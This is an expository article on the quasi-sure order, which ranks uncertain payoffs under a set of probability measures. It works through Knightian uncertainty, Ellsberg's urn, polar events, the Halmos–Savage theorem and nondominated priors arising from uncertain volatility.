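# The quasi-sure order: comparing uncertain payoffs under a set of probability measures

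## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and the terms needed to compare payoffs

The quasi-sure order is a rule for ranking uncertain payoffs when people consider several probability measures plausible and cannot settle on one. It ranks one payoff at least as high as another only if the first is at least as large with probability one under every one of these measures. Economists and mathematicians use the rule to study decisions and markets under Knightian uncertainty, meaning situations that no single probability distribution captures.

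### Knight's distinction

Knightian uncertainty is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with throws of a perfect die, or from records, as with fires. Nobody can tell whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer that covers thousands of buildings knows roughly what share of them will. Under uncertainty, the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. A manufacturer who must guess what buyers will want in two years faces uncertainty.

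Knight needed the distinction to explain profit. Competition tends to push the price of a good down to its cost, and a measurable risk becomes part of that cost. Chapter VII of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of champagne makers, who lose a nearly constant proportion of their bottles to bursting and charge for the loss as they charge for labour. Only unmeasurable uncertainty leaves a gap between price and cost that competition cannot close.

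Economists now use "risk" more broadly than Knight did. Grant and Quiggin (2001), in *A Model-Free Definition of Increasing Uncertainty*, point out that Knight's "risk" covered only probabilities based on frequencies, where pooling many cases can remove the danger. He counted a personal degree of belief as uncertainty, however definite it was. Today "risk" means that there is a probability, from whatever source, and "uncertainty" means that there is none. Economists could not draw this distinction properly until Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage had worked out what a personal probability is. The strongest result of this kind is Savage's theorem of 1954, which Formenti (2026) summarises in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. If a person's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility under one probability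 measure, which the preferences determine uniquely. The manufacturer's guess about demand then counts as a probability just as much as the die's one in six does.

Anyone who accepts the axioms in every situation has little need for a separate category of uncertainty when making choices. Knight came close to conceding this in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He described a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls, but not how many of each, and who must bet on red or black. Knight wrote that the man "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal".

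### An urn that no single probability fits

Forty years later, Ellsberg (1961) cast doubt on this in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which described situations where many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms nor wish to. The best known uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The number of black balls, *k*, may be anything from 0 to 60. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays $90 or nothing.

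| Bet on | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn | Expected value with *k* black balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | $90 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| black | $0 | $90 | $0 | $*k* |
| red or yellow | $90 | $0 | $90 | $(90 − *k*) |
| black or yellow | $0 | $90 | $90 | $60 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each preference is sensible on its own, since the preferred bet has known odds, but no single probability measure is consistent with both. Preferring red to black means treating red as more likely than black. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means treating black as more likely than red, because yellow contributes equally to both bets. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the pattern either, because all four bets have the same two possible prizes. The pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle,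 under which a preference between two bets should not depend on the amount they pay in cases where they pay the same. Here the preference reverses when the common payment on yellow rises from $0 to $90.

A set of 61 probability measures describes the urn. For each whole number *k* from 0 to 60, one measure gives red the probability 30/90, black *k*/90 and yellow (60 − *k*)/90. The information about the urn supports all of them equally. A measure that people take seriously as a description of the world is called a prior. Across the 61 priors, the expected value of the bet on red stays at $30, while the expected value of the bet on black ranges from $0 to $60. A cautious person who judges each bet by its lowest expected value compares $30 with $0 in the first pair of bets and $60 with $30 in the second, and so makes the combination of choices that no single prior allows. This is the maxmin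 rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, one of several rules that Formenti reviews.

Like Knight's bettor, someone could still treat all 61 compositions as equally likely. Averaging them gives each colour a probability of one third, so a person with that prior is indifferent within each pair. Nothing known about the urn rules this out, but the equal weights come from ignorance of how the urn was filled rather than from evidence. Formenti reports an argument by Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler that any particular prior adopted on such grounds is to that extent arbitrary, and that it may be more rational to admit that the information does not single one out.

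The evidence on how people actually choose is mixed. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choices of 154 subjects who repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each paying one token in a different state. Subjects knew that state 2 had probability 1/3 and that states 1 and 3 shared the remaining 2/3 in some unknown way. Suppose a subject buys more of the security for state 2 than of any other, both when the security for state 1 is the cheapest and when the security for state 3 is. Under a single prior, the first choice makes sense only if state 1 has a probability below 1/3, and the second only if state 3 does. Those two probabilities must add up to 2/3, so no single prior can explain both choices, which is Ellsberg's pattern in a market setting.

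Across the whole sample, however, choices were about as consistent with expected utility as in a companion experiment where subjects knew all three probabilities. A model with a fixed probability of one third per state was the better fit for 44.8 percent of the subjects, and a model that weighs best and worst cases over several priors was the better fit for 42.9 percent. Given these results, Dembo and colleagues warn against treating any one model as universal. The case for using a set of priors therefore rests more on what the available information supports than on how people typically behave.

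Ellsberg's urn is also an unusually favorable example, because the true composition is certain to be among the 61. In questions of war, disease or economic crisis, as Formenti stresses, people may have to admit that every model they can write down is wrong. The quasi-sure order takes the set of priors as given, so a comparison of payoffs that holds under every prior in the set can still fail under a model that the set leaves out.

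### States, events, payoffs and null events

A state of the world is a full description of everything that affects the payoffs. The urn's three states are red, black and yellow. Mathematicians write Ω for the set of all states. An event is a set of states that can be given a probability, such as "red or yellow". With three states, all eight subsets of Ω can be events. When Ω is very large, as when each state is a possible path of a share price over a year, it is often impossible to assign probabilities with the desired properties to every subset. The events then form a smaller family of subsets. This family is a σ-algebra, which means that it contains Ω, the complement of each of its members and the union of any sequence of its members.

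A payoff is a measurable function that gives an amount of money in each state. Measurable means that for every amount *c*, the states in which the payoff is at most *c* form an event, so that "the chance of getting $50 or less" is defined. If the only events besides the empty set and Ω were "red" and "not red", the bet on black would not be measurable, because it pays nothing exactly when the ball is red or yellow, and that set would not be an event. Ordinary contracts meet the condition. For the urn, a payoff is a list of three amounts in the order red, black, yellow, so the bet on red is (90, 0, 0).

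A probability measure *P* assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. It assigns 1 to Ω, and for any sequence of events that do not overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. An event with *P*-probability zero is a null event of *P*. A statement holds *P*-almost surely if it holds everywhere outside some null event of *P*. If the urn has no black balls, "black" is a null event, and the bet on black is almost surely equal to a payoff of zero.

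A null event can still occur. If a pointer stops at a uniformly random point on a circle, each point has probability zero, yet the pointer stops at one of them. A contract that pays a million dollars only if the pointer stops exactly at the top is almost surely worthless, even though it pays in one state.

Whether an event is null depends on the measure, so measures can be compared by their null events. One measure dominates another if every null event of the first is also null for the second. Three of the urn's priors illustrate this, where the subscript is the number of black balls.

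| Prior | Red | Black | Yellow | Nonempty null events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | black |
| P₃₀ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | none |
| P₆₀ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | yellow |

P₃₀ dominates P₀ because the only null event under P₃₀ is the empty set, which is null under every measure. P₀ does not dominate P₃₀, because black is null under P₀ but has probability 1/3 under P₃₀. Neither P₀ nor P₆₀ dominates the other. Domination depends only on which events are null, not on the sizes of the positive probabilities. P₁, with one black ball, and P₅₉, with 59, have the same null events and so dominate each other, even though the expected payoff of a bet on black is very different under the two measures.

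Liebrich, Maggis and Svindland (2020), in *Model Uncertainty*, speak of pure risk when the set of priors has one member, and of dominated uncertainty when one probability measure dominates every member. The urn is a case of dominated uncertainty because P₃₀ dominates all 61 priors. With infinitely many states, there can also be sets of priors that no probability measure dominates.

### Orders that leave some pairs unranked

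Payoffs can be ranked by different kinds of order. The notation *x* ≤ *y* means that *y* ranks at least as high as *x*. The relation is a preorder if *x* ≤ *x* for every *x*, and if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z* together imply *x* ≤ *z*. It is a partial order if, in addition, *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *x* together imply *x* = *y*. Ranking people by height gives a preorder but usually not a partial order, because two different people can be equally tall.

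In the almost-sure order of P₀, *X* is at most *Y* if *X* ≤ *Y* holds P₀-almost surely. The bet on black, (0, 90, 0), and the zero payoff, (0, 0, 0), are then each at most the other even though they are different functions, so this order is only a preorder. Mathematicians usually treat payoffs that are almost surely equal as one object, which turns the preorder into a partial order.

A preorder is complete if it ranks every pair in at least one direction. A pair that it ranks in neither direction is incomparable. For example, suppose one shopping basket ranks at least as high as another if it holds at least as much of each good. A basket with 4 apples and 2 loaves then ranks above one with 3 apples and 2 loaves. But a basket with 3 apples and 2 loaves and one with 2 apples and 5 loaves are incomparable, because the first has more apples and the second has more loaves.

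Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If a shopper were exactly indifferent between those two baskets, adding one apple to the first would make them prefer it. Under the order on baskets, however, 4 apples and 2 loaves are still incomparable with 2 apples and 5 loaves.

Prices would complete the order, but the resulting ranking would depend on the prices. If apples and loaves cost $1 each, the basket with 3 apples and 2 loaves costs $5 and the one with 2 apples and 5 loaves costs $7. If apples go up to $5 each, the baskets cost $17 and $15, and the ranking reverses. A payoff is a basket of this sort, with one good for each state. A prior's probabilities act as the prices, and the expected value is the basket's cost. The bet on red has the higher expected value if the urn holds 10 black balls ($30 against $10), but the bet on black does if it holds 50 ($50 against $30).

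Models of asset prices usually assume that all traders share one prior and therefore agree on which events are negligible. Burzoni, Riedel and Soner (2019), in *Viability and Arbitrage under Knightian Uncertainty*, drop the shared prior and assume only a shared preorder on payoffs, a common view of when one contract is better than another. Each trader still has a complete ranking of all payoffs, which must respect the common order for every pair that order ranks. Two traders can therefore rank the bets on red and on black differently if the common order does not rank that pair.

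Several people may accept the same set of priors without agreeing on how to weight them, which one is best, or what attitude to take to risk. The common set still suggests a shared order, the quasi-sure order, by which they can rank some payoffs together.

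## How a set of priors ranks payoffs

The quasi-sure order compares payoffs while ignoring the events that every prior rules out. For example, a central bank is about to set its interest rate, and there are four states: it holds the rate, cuts it, raises it or cancels the meeting. Two economic models seem plausible. In the first, a recession is coming and the bank never raises the rate. In the second, inflation is coming and the bank never cuts it.

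| | Hold | Cut | Raise | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession prior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflation prior | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Upper probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |

### Upper probabilities and polar events

The upper probability of an event *A*, under a set 𝒫 of priors, is

*c*(*A*) = sup { *P*(*A*) : *P* in 𝒫 }.

Here sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that is at least as large as every *P*(*A*). It is the largest of these probabilities when there are finitely many priors, but with infinitely many it can be a value that no prior assigns to *A*. For example, if the first prior gives *A* probability 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on, then *c*(*A*) = 1.

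Upper probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. The event "cut or raise" has probability 1/2 under the recession prior and 3/4 under the inflation prior, so its upper probability is 3/4, although those of "cut" and "raise" sum to 5/4. Denis, Hu and Peng (2008), in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation*, list the properties that remain. Upper probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a larger event never has a smaller one. They are also countably subadditive, meaning that the upper probability of a union of a sequence of events is at most the sum of the separate upper probabilities. To see why, take any prior *P* in the set:

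*P*(*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ …) ≤ *P*(*A*₁) + *P*(*A*₂) + … ≤ *c*(*A*₁) + *c*(*A*₂) + …

The bound on the right is the same for every prior, so it also holds for the supremum of the left-hand side.

An event is polar if its upper probability is zero, which happens exactly when every prior gives it probability zero. The null events of the recession prior are the empty event, "raise", "cancel" and "raise or cancel". Those of the inflation prior are the empty event, "cut", "cancel" and "cut or cancel". Only the empty event and "cancel" are null under both priors, so they are the polar events. A statement holds quasi-surely if it holds everywhere outside a polar event.

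Countable subadditivity implies that the union of a sequence of polar events is polar. An uncountable union of polar events may not be polar, even with a single prior. For example, the randomly stopping pointer has probability zero of stopping at any given point, but together the points make up the whole circle, which has probability one.

### Comparing two payoffs

For payoffs *X* and *Y*, let {*X* > *Y*} be the set of states in which *X* pays more than *Y*. A state is in this set exactly when some rational number *q* satisfies *X* > *q* ≥ *Y* there. For each *q*, the states where this holds form an event. There are countably many rational numbers, so the union of these events, {*X* > *Y*}, is also an event and therefore has an upper probability.

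In the quasi-sure order, *X* is at most *Y* if {*X* > *Y*} is polar:

*X* ≤ *Y* quasi-surely if and only if *c*({*X* > *Y*}) = 0.

Four contracts on the central bank's decision show what this means in practice.

| Contract | Hold | Cut | Raise | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | $10 | $20 | $30 | $0 |
| G | $10 | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| H | $10 | $25 | $20 | $0 |
| K | $15 | $25 | $30 | −$40 |

K is quasi-surely at least F and quasi-surely at least H, because it pays less than either only if the bank cancels the meeting, which is a polar event. F and H are incomparable because F pays more after a rise, which has probability 3/4 under the inflation prior, and H pays more after a cut, which has probability 1/2 under the recession prior.

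F and G differ only on a polar event, so each is at most the other in the quasi-sure order. Langner and Svindland (2022), in *Bipolar Theorems for Sets of Non-negative Random Variables*, group payoffs into the same class if they are quasi-surely equal, and treat each class as one object. In the example, a class is a list of three amounts, for hold, cut and raise. This grouping works as long as the set of priors stays the same, because each prior in the set gives all members of a class the same expected value. A measure outside the set may give them different expected values. For example, if "hold" has probability 0.9 and "cancel" 0.1, the expected value of F is $9 and that of G is $14.

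The quasi-sure order is a preorder on payoffs and a partial order on classes. The proof has four steps.

- *Every payoff is at most itself.* The event {*X* > *X*} is empty, and the empty event is polar.
- *Rankings carry over along a chain.* Suppose *X* ≤ *Y* and *Y* ≤ *Z* quasi-surely. In any state where *X* pays more than *Z*, either *X* pays more than *Y* or *Y* pays more than *Z*. So {*X* > *Z*} lies inside {*X* > *Y*} ∪ {*Y* > *Z*}, a union of two polar events, and is therefore polar.
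- *Two payoffs that are each at most the other belong to the same class.* They differ exactly on {*X* > *Y*} ∪ {*Y* > *X*}, which is polar.
- *The ranking of two classes does not depend on which members represent them.* Replacing *X* and *Y* by other members of their classes changes them only on polar events, so it can enlarge {*X* > *Y*} only by a polar event.

Quasi-sure limits also preserve the ranking. If each payoff in a sequence is quasi-surely at most *Y*, and the sequence converges quasi-surely to *X*, then *X* is quasi-surely at most *Y*. Each comparison may fail on its own polar event, but the union of these events is still polar.

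The same reasoning gives a measure of a payoff's size. If some constant is quasi-surely at least the absolute value of *X*, there is a smallest such constant, and this is the size of *X*. For K it is $30, because the $40 loss occurs only in a polar event.

### Sums, multiples, maxima and minima

Adding the same payoff *Z* to both sides of a comparison does not change the result, because *X* + *Z* exceeds *Y* + *Z* in exactly the states where *X* exceeds *Y*. Multiplying both sides by a positive number does not change it either, but multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking. These are among the conditions that Burzoni and colleagues place on a common order. They also require it to agree with the pointwise order, so that a payoff at least as large as another in every state ranks at least as high. The quasi-sure order meets this condition because {*X* > *Y*} is empty when *Y* is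 at least as large as *X* in every state.

The relation *X* ≤ *Y* holds quasi-surely exactly when *Y* − *X* is quasi-surely nonnegative. The difference K − F is (5, 5, 0, −40), which is negative only if the bank cancels. Anyone who swaps F for K therefore gains or breaks even unless the bank cancels, whatever else they own.

Many everyday preferences depend on the rest of a person's portfolio. A homeowner may value fire insurance on their house more than a lottery ticket with the same price, while a stranger might prefer the ticket. The quasi-sure order does not rank the two contracts if each pays more than the other with positive probability under some prior.

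The maximum of two payoffs *X* and *Y* pays the larger of the two amounts in each state, and the minimum pays the smaller. The maximum is at least *X* and at least *Y* everywhere, and it is the least such payoff in the quasi-sure order. If *Z* is quasi-surely at least both *X* and *Y*, the maximum can exceed *Z* only on {*X* > *Z*} ∪ {*Y* > *Z*}, which is polar. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the minimum is the greatest payoff that is at most both *X* and *Y*. The maximum of F and H is (10, 25, 30, 0), which is the payoff to someone who can choose between F and H after the bank has decided. Their minimum is (10, 20, 20, 0). K is also at least F and H, but it is not the least such payoff, because it pays $5 more than the maximum if the bank holds the rate.

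These properties make the classes of payoffs a vector lattice, which is a vector space with an order that is preserved by addition and nonnegative scaling, and in which any two elements have a maximum and a minimum. Any finite number of payoffs therefore also has a maximum and a minimum.

### What happens when the set of priors changes

An event is polar exactly when it is null under every prior, so *X* ≤ *Y* quasi-surely if and only if *X* ≤ *Y* almost surely under each prior in the set. *Fatou Closedness under Model Uncertainty* (Maggis, Meyer-Brandis and Svindland, 2016) uses this prior-by-prior condition as the definition. It is equivalent to requiring *X* ≤ *Y* outside a single polar event, because the comparison fails on the same event, {*X* > *Y*}, whichever prior is used.

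An order can be treated as the set of all pairs (*X*, *Y*) with *X* at most *Y*. The quasi-sure order contains the pairs that belong to every prior's almost-sure order, so it is the intersection of those orders. The recession prior's order contains (F, H), because H pays at least as much as F if the bank holds or cuts. The inflation prior's order contains (H, F) instead. Neither pair is in both orders, so the quasi-sure order does not rank F and H.

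Adding a prior can therefore remove pairs from the list but cannot add any. Suppose a third model allows for a crisis in which the bank cancels its meeting, and assigns probability 0.9 to "hold" and 0.1 to "cancel". Cancellation is no longer polar. K is no longer quasi-surely at least F, since it pays $40 less if the bank cancels. F is still at most G, but G is no longer at most F, so two payoffs that counted as equal are now strictly ranked.

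The third prior would have the same effect if it gave cancellation a probability of one in a million. The quasi-sure order depends only on which events are polar, not on how likely the other events are, so errors in the probabilities do not affect it unless they change which events are polar. The choice of which priors to include is very important, because a single prior that gives one event a tiny probability can remove rankings that hold under all the others.

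Two sets of priors give the same order if and only if they have the same polar events. A contract that pays $1 when *A* occurs and nothing otherwise is quasi-surely at most zero exactly when *A* is polar, so anyone who knows the order can work out the polar events. Langner and Svindland point out that, to prove a comparison holds under every prior in an awkward set, it is enough to prove it under every prior in a more convenient set with the same polar events.

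Adding mixtures of priors to the set does not change the order. A mixture gives each of several priors a weight, with the weights summing to one, and averages their probabilities. A polar event has probability zero under every prior, so its average probability is also zero. Klein and Köstenberger (2026), in *Can the L^1-L^∞ duality be restored for non-dominated families of probability measures?*, note that adding every mixture of finitely many priors, or of a sequence of priors, leaves the polar events unchanged.

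### From one prior to every possible prior

With a single prior, the upper probability is that prior, the polar events are its null events, and the quasi-sure order is its almost-sure order. The other extreme is a set that contains every point mass, meaning every measure that puts probability one on a single state. Liebrich and colleagues give this example for states that are numbers between 0 and 1. Any nonempty event contains some state, and the point mass on that state gives the event probability one. So only the empty event is polar, and the quasi-sure order is the pointwise order, which ranks *X* at most *Y* exactly when *X* ≤ *Y* in every state.

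Langner and Svindland observe that the set of all probability measures on the same states also gives the pointwise order, so someone who refuses to rule out any measure is left with that order. Even the pointer contract that pays only at the exact top of the circle ranks strictly above zero once the set includes the point mass there.

Ellsberg's urn reaches this extreme with just two priors, the one with no black balls and the one with no yellow balls. No nonempty event is null under both, so together they give the pointwise order. Including the other 59 priors for the urn doesn't change the order.

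### Capacity theory and the first uses in finance

The mathematics behind upper probabilities started in physics with the study of Newtonian capacity, which is how much electric charge a body can hold at a given voltage. Mathematicians wanted to know whether approximating a complicated set from inside and from outside gives the same capacity. Choquet (1954), in *Theory of capacities*, showed that it does for a very wide class of sets. To prove this, he developed a general theory of set functions that do not add up as measures do.

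The word "quasi-surely" came into probability theory later, with a different meaning. Khoshnevisan (2004), in *Brownian Sheet and Quasi-Sure Analysis*, traces it to David Williams, who drew on work by Paul Malliavin, and credits Masatoshi Fukushima with making the subject popular. This meaning involves Brownian motion, a continuous random path that many models use to describe prices. In the definition, the whole path changes randomly over time but is a Brownian motion at each moment. A property holds quasi-surely if, with probability one, the path has it at every moment.

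For example, a Brownian path almost surely does not end at exactly zero. As the path changes, however, its endpoint hits zero at some moment with probability one. "The path does not end at zero" therefore holds almost surely but not quasi-surely. This example does not involve a set of priors, because the path has the same distribution at every moment.

Denis and Martini (2006), in *A theoretical framework for the pricing of contingent claims*, brought capacities and quasi-sure statements to the pricing of financial contracts under a set of priors. They sought the smallest initial amount of money with which a trader can quasi-surely cover a contract's payoff by trading in the underlying asset.

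Their capacity differs from the upper probability because it uses root-mean-square values, which simplify the calculations, and approximates events from outside by open sets. An event with capacity zero is null under every prior, but an event that is null under every prior can have positive capacity. Suppose the priors describe a price with volatility 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, where volatility is the size of the price's random fluctuations. The event that the price never moves is null under each of these priors. But any open set of price paths that contains the constant path has a probability close to one once the volatility is small enough, so the event has capacity one. Denis and Martini proved that for payoffs that bounded continuous payoffs can approximate closely under all the priors at once, a ranking that holds almost surely under every prior also holds quasi-surely in the stricter sense.

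Denis and colleagues later used the simpler definition *c*(*A*) = sup *P*(*A*), which makes the two conditions equivalent for every payoff. Uncertain volatility motivated both works. In that setting, no single probability measure dominates all the priors, and the priors are typically mutually singular, meaning that for any two of them, some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second.

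## When one probability measure can replace the whole set, and when none can

The quasi-sure order for some sets of priors is the same as the almost-sure order under a single probability measure, but no such measure exists for others, including the volatility models that motivated Denis and Martini. Liebrich and colleagues therefore add nondominated uncertainty as a third case, alongside pure risk and dominated uncertainty.

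| Case | Set of priors | Quasi-sure order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure risk | A single prior | That prior's almost-sure order | An urn with known contents |
| Dominated uncertainty | One probability measure dominates every prior | The almost-sure order of a mixture of priors | Ellsberg's urn |
| Nondominated uncertainty | No probability measure dominates every prior | Not the almost-sure order of any probability measure | A share whose volatility may be any number from 10% to 30% |

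Pure risk is an extreme case of dominated uncertainty, because every measure dominates itself. The classification matters because standard financial tools assume one case or another. Value-at-risk, for example, is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with only a small stated probability. It depends on how the payoff is distributed under one prior, so Liebrich and colleagues place it under pure risk. Pricing methods that switch from one probability measure to another need a common reference measure, so they belong to dominated uncertainty.

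### Building one measure from countably many priors

A measure that dominates the set may still give the wrong order. In the central bank example, the measure that gives each of the four states probability 1/4 dominates both priors, because its only null event is the empty one. But it gives cancellation a positive probability, so contract K no longer ranks at least as high as F, as with the crisis prior. The average of the two priors gives "hold" 3/8, "cut" 1/4, "raise" 3/8 and "cancel" 0. It gives the right order because its null events are exactly the polar events.

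Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage proved in 1949 that every dominated set has a mixture of this kind. Cassese (2014), in *The Theorem of Halmos and Savage under Finite Additivity*, describes their result as a lemma from a classic statistics paper that later proved useful in many other fields, including mathematical finance. It shows that a dominated set always contains a countable list of priors *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, … with the following property: an event that is null under every prior on the list is null under every prior in the set. The mixture is then

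*P*\* = ½ *P*₁ + ¼ *P*₂ + ⅛ *P*₃ + …

If the list is finite, repeating its last prior forever makes it infinite. All the weights are positive, so *P*\*(*A*) is zero exactly when every prior on the list gives *A* probability zero, that is, when *A* is polar. The almost-sure order of *P*\* is therefore the quasi-sure order.

The proof in *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) starts from any probability measure *μ* that dominates the set and has three steps.

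- *Find the support of each prior.* Among the null events of a prior *P*, choose one with the largest possible *μ*-probability. One exists, because if a sequence of null events has *μ*-probabilities that approach the supremum, the union of the sequence is also null and reaches it. The complement of the chosen event is the support of *P*. An event is null under *P* exactly when the part of it inside the support is null under *μ*.
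- *Cover as much as possible with countably many priors.* Each countable list of priors has a combined support, the union of the separate supports. Some list has a combined support with the largest possible *μ*-probability, because merging a sequence of countable lists gives another countable list.
- *Check that the list leaves nothing out.* Suppose the support of some other prior *Q* extended beyond the combined support by an event of positive *μ*-probability. Adding *Q* to the list would then increase a probability that is already as large as possible. So the support of *Q* lies inside the combined support, apart from a *μ*-null event, and any event that is null under the whole list is also null under *Q*.

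The proof takes unions of infinite sequences of events, so it needs probabilities to add up over such sequences when the events are disjoint. Cassese points out that many decision theorists, following de Finetti, only require probabilities to add up over finitely many disjoint events. The original proof then fails, but Cassese proves a similar theorem by splitting measures into parts. This theorem needs a stronger form of domination, in which events with a small enough probability under the dominating measure must also have a small probability under the others.

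The weights in *P*\* are arbitrary. Giving the recession prior a weight of 99% instead of 50% leaves the mixture's null events unchanged, although it changes the expected value of almost every contract. So *P*\* can replace the set of priors for the quasi-sure order, but it doesn't measure how likely a recession is.

### Wide disagreement under one almost-sure order

Every set of priors on a countable state space is dominated. If the states are ω₁, ω₂, ω₃, …, the measure that gives each ωₙ probability 1/2ⁿ assigns positive probability to every nonempty event, so it dominates every other measure. For example, if the state is the number of storms next year and someone rules out no probability measure, the quasi-sure order is the pointwise order, which is also the almost-sure order under this one measure.

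Any countable set of priors is also dominated, however many states there are, because a mixture that gives each prior positive weight dominates them all. A nondominated set therefore requires uncountably many states and uncountably many priors.

Even these two conditions together are not enough. Let the state be a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a harvest that survives the winter. A density describes a prior by comparing it with the uniform distribution: where the density is 2, outcomes are twice as likely as under the uniform distribution. Consider all the priors with densities between 0.5 and 2. There are uncountably many of them, and for every event *A*, each one satisfies

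½ · length(*A*) ≤ *P*(*A*) ≤ 2 · length(*A*).

So each of these priors gives *A* probability zero exactly when *A* has length zero, as the uniform distribution does. The quasi-sure order is therefore the almost-sure order under the uniform distribution.

The priors still disagree widely about probabilities, but this disagreement doesn't affect the quasi-sure order. One prior has density 2 below 1/3 and density 0.5 above it, so it gives a probability of 2/3 to the event that less than a third of the harvest survives. Another has density 0.5 below 1/3 and 1.25 above it, so it gives the same event a probability of 1/6. A contract that pays $60 in this event has an expected value of $40 under the first prior and $10 under the second.

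Uncertainty about a share's average growth rate has equally little effect. Klein and Köstenberger consider a share with constant growth rate and volatility over a fixed period. If the volatility is known, priors with different growth rates have the same null events, so any one of them dominates the rest. A trader who does not know whether the share will tend to gain 10% a year or lose 5% can therefore use either prior to rank payoffs almost surely.

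### Why a probability measure cannot cover uncountably many disjoint events

Counting disjoint events is usually enough to show that a set of priors is not dominated. Suppose we have a collection of disjoint events and a probability measure *Q*. For each whole number *m* ≥ 2, fewer than *m* of the events can have probability above 1/*m*, because *m* such events would have a total probability above one. Every positive probability is above 1/*m* for some *m*, so going through *m* = 2, 3, 4, … lists all the events with positive probability, adding only finitely many at each step. Therefore, only countably many of the events can have positive probability under *Q*.

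Now suppose there are uncountably many priors, each giving probability one to its own event, and these events are disjoint. A dominating measure would have to give each event positive probability, because any event that is null under the dominating measure is null under every prior. No probability measure can give positive probability to uncountably many disjoint events, so the set is not dominated. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) notes that the same argument works for any uncountable collection of mutually singular priors.

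The simplest example of a set that no single measure can replace is the set of all point masses on the numbers from 0 to 1. Any probability measure *Q* gives positive probability to at most countably many of these numbers, and there are uncountably many, so some *x* has probability zero under *Q* but probability one under its own point mass. The quasi-sure order for this set is the pointwise order, so no probability measure has the pointwise order on an interval as its almost-sure order. With Ellsberg's three states, however, the almost-sure order of P₃₀ is the pointwise order.

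A set of priors can fail to be dominated even when its members are less extreme than point masses. Liebrich and colleagues discuss a model of innovation in which people know the probabilities of familiar states but have no information about the new states that an invention creates. For example, a seed company may know the distribution of rainfall but not what share of a new crop will survive a drought. For each share from 0 to 1, its set of priors includes one that combines the known rainfall distribution with certainty about that share. Each prior gives probability one to a different share, so the set is not dominated.

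A nondominated set can also appear in a simple market. In a one-step model that Klein and Köstenberger study, a share either falls to a price *d* or rises to a price *u*, and only ranges for these two prices are known. Suppose the share costs $100 today, *d* is between $80 and $90, and *u* is between $110 and $120. One prior allows only $80 and $120, another allows only $81 and $119, and for each *d* in the range, some prior allows only *d* and 200 − *d*. The set is not dominated because there are uncountably many of these pairs and no two share a price.

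If prices move in whole cents, however, there are only 2,002 possible prices, so the set becomes dominated and the standard mathematical tools are available again. But the order hardly changes, and payoffs are not noticeably easier to compare. In both versions, each possible price has positive probability under some prior, so one payoff is quasi-surely at least another only if it pays at least as much at every possible price.

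### How a price path reveals its volatility

Constant but unknown volatility is a more important example in finance. Suppose the logarithm of a share's price follows a Brownian motion with volatility σ. For small movements, changes in the logarithm are close to percentage changes in the price. A volatility of 20% means the logarithm's change over a year has a standard deviation of 0.20, and so a variance of 0.04. Each σ from 10% to 30% gives one prior on the set of continuous price paths over the year.

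A path's realised variance, also called its quadratic variation, measures how much the path fluctuates. If we divide the year into *n* equal periods and add up the squared changes in the logarithm over each period, the realised variance is the limit of that sum as *n* grows. For a path that rises smoothly, the sum shrinks to zero. For example, if the logarithm rises steadily by 0.1 over the year, each change is 0.1/*n*, and the *n* squares add up to 0.01/*n*.

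A Brownian path is so jagged that its total does not shrink to zero. With a volatility of 20% and no average growth, each change has a variance of 0.04/*n*, so the *n* squares add up to 0.04 on average. The standard deviation of the total is

0.04 × √(2/*n*),

which is about 0.0036 for 252 trading days and about 0.00006 for a million periods. As the periods get shorter, the randomness averages out and the total settles at 0.04. Steady growth does not change the limit, because its contribution disappears just as it does for the smooth path.

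To see that the total converges with probability one, halve the periods again and again, so that *n* = 2, 4, 8 and so on. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a large deviation by the variance. With 2ᵏ periods, the probability that the total misses 0.04 by more than ε is at most

2 × 0.04² / (2ᵏ × ε²).

These bounds halve at each step, so their sum over all *k* is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one only finitely many of the totals differ from 0.04 by more than ε. This holds for every ε > 0, so the totals converge to 0.04 with probability one.

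The prior with volatility σ therefore gives probability one to the set of paths with realised variance σ². A path has only one realised variance, so the sets for different volatilities are disjoint. There are uncountably many volatilities between 10% and 30%, so no probability measure dominates all the priors.

This argument works only if realised variance means the same thing under every prior. Textbooks often define it under one given probability measure, which leaves it undefined on that measure's null events. Soner, Touzi and Zhang (2011), in *Quasi-sure Stochastic Analysis through Aggregation*, use a definition that applies to each path separately and agrees with the usual one almost surely under every prior in a very large class. They illustrate it with two priors, under which the variance grows by 1 and by 2 per unit of time. The sets of paths with these two growth rates are disjoint,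 and each prior gives probability 1 to its own set, so the priors are mutually singular.

In many models, traders know only that the volatility stays between two bounds, and it may change over time or depend on past prices. This larger set of priors includes those with constant volatility between the bounds. A measure that dominated the larger set would also dominate the constant-volatility priors, so the larger set is not dominated either. Burzoni and colleagues name models of random volatility, interest rates and credit risk as the most prominent cases in which a reference measure may not exist.

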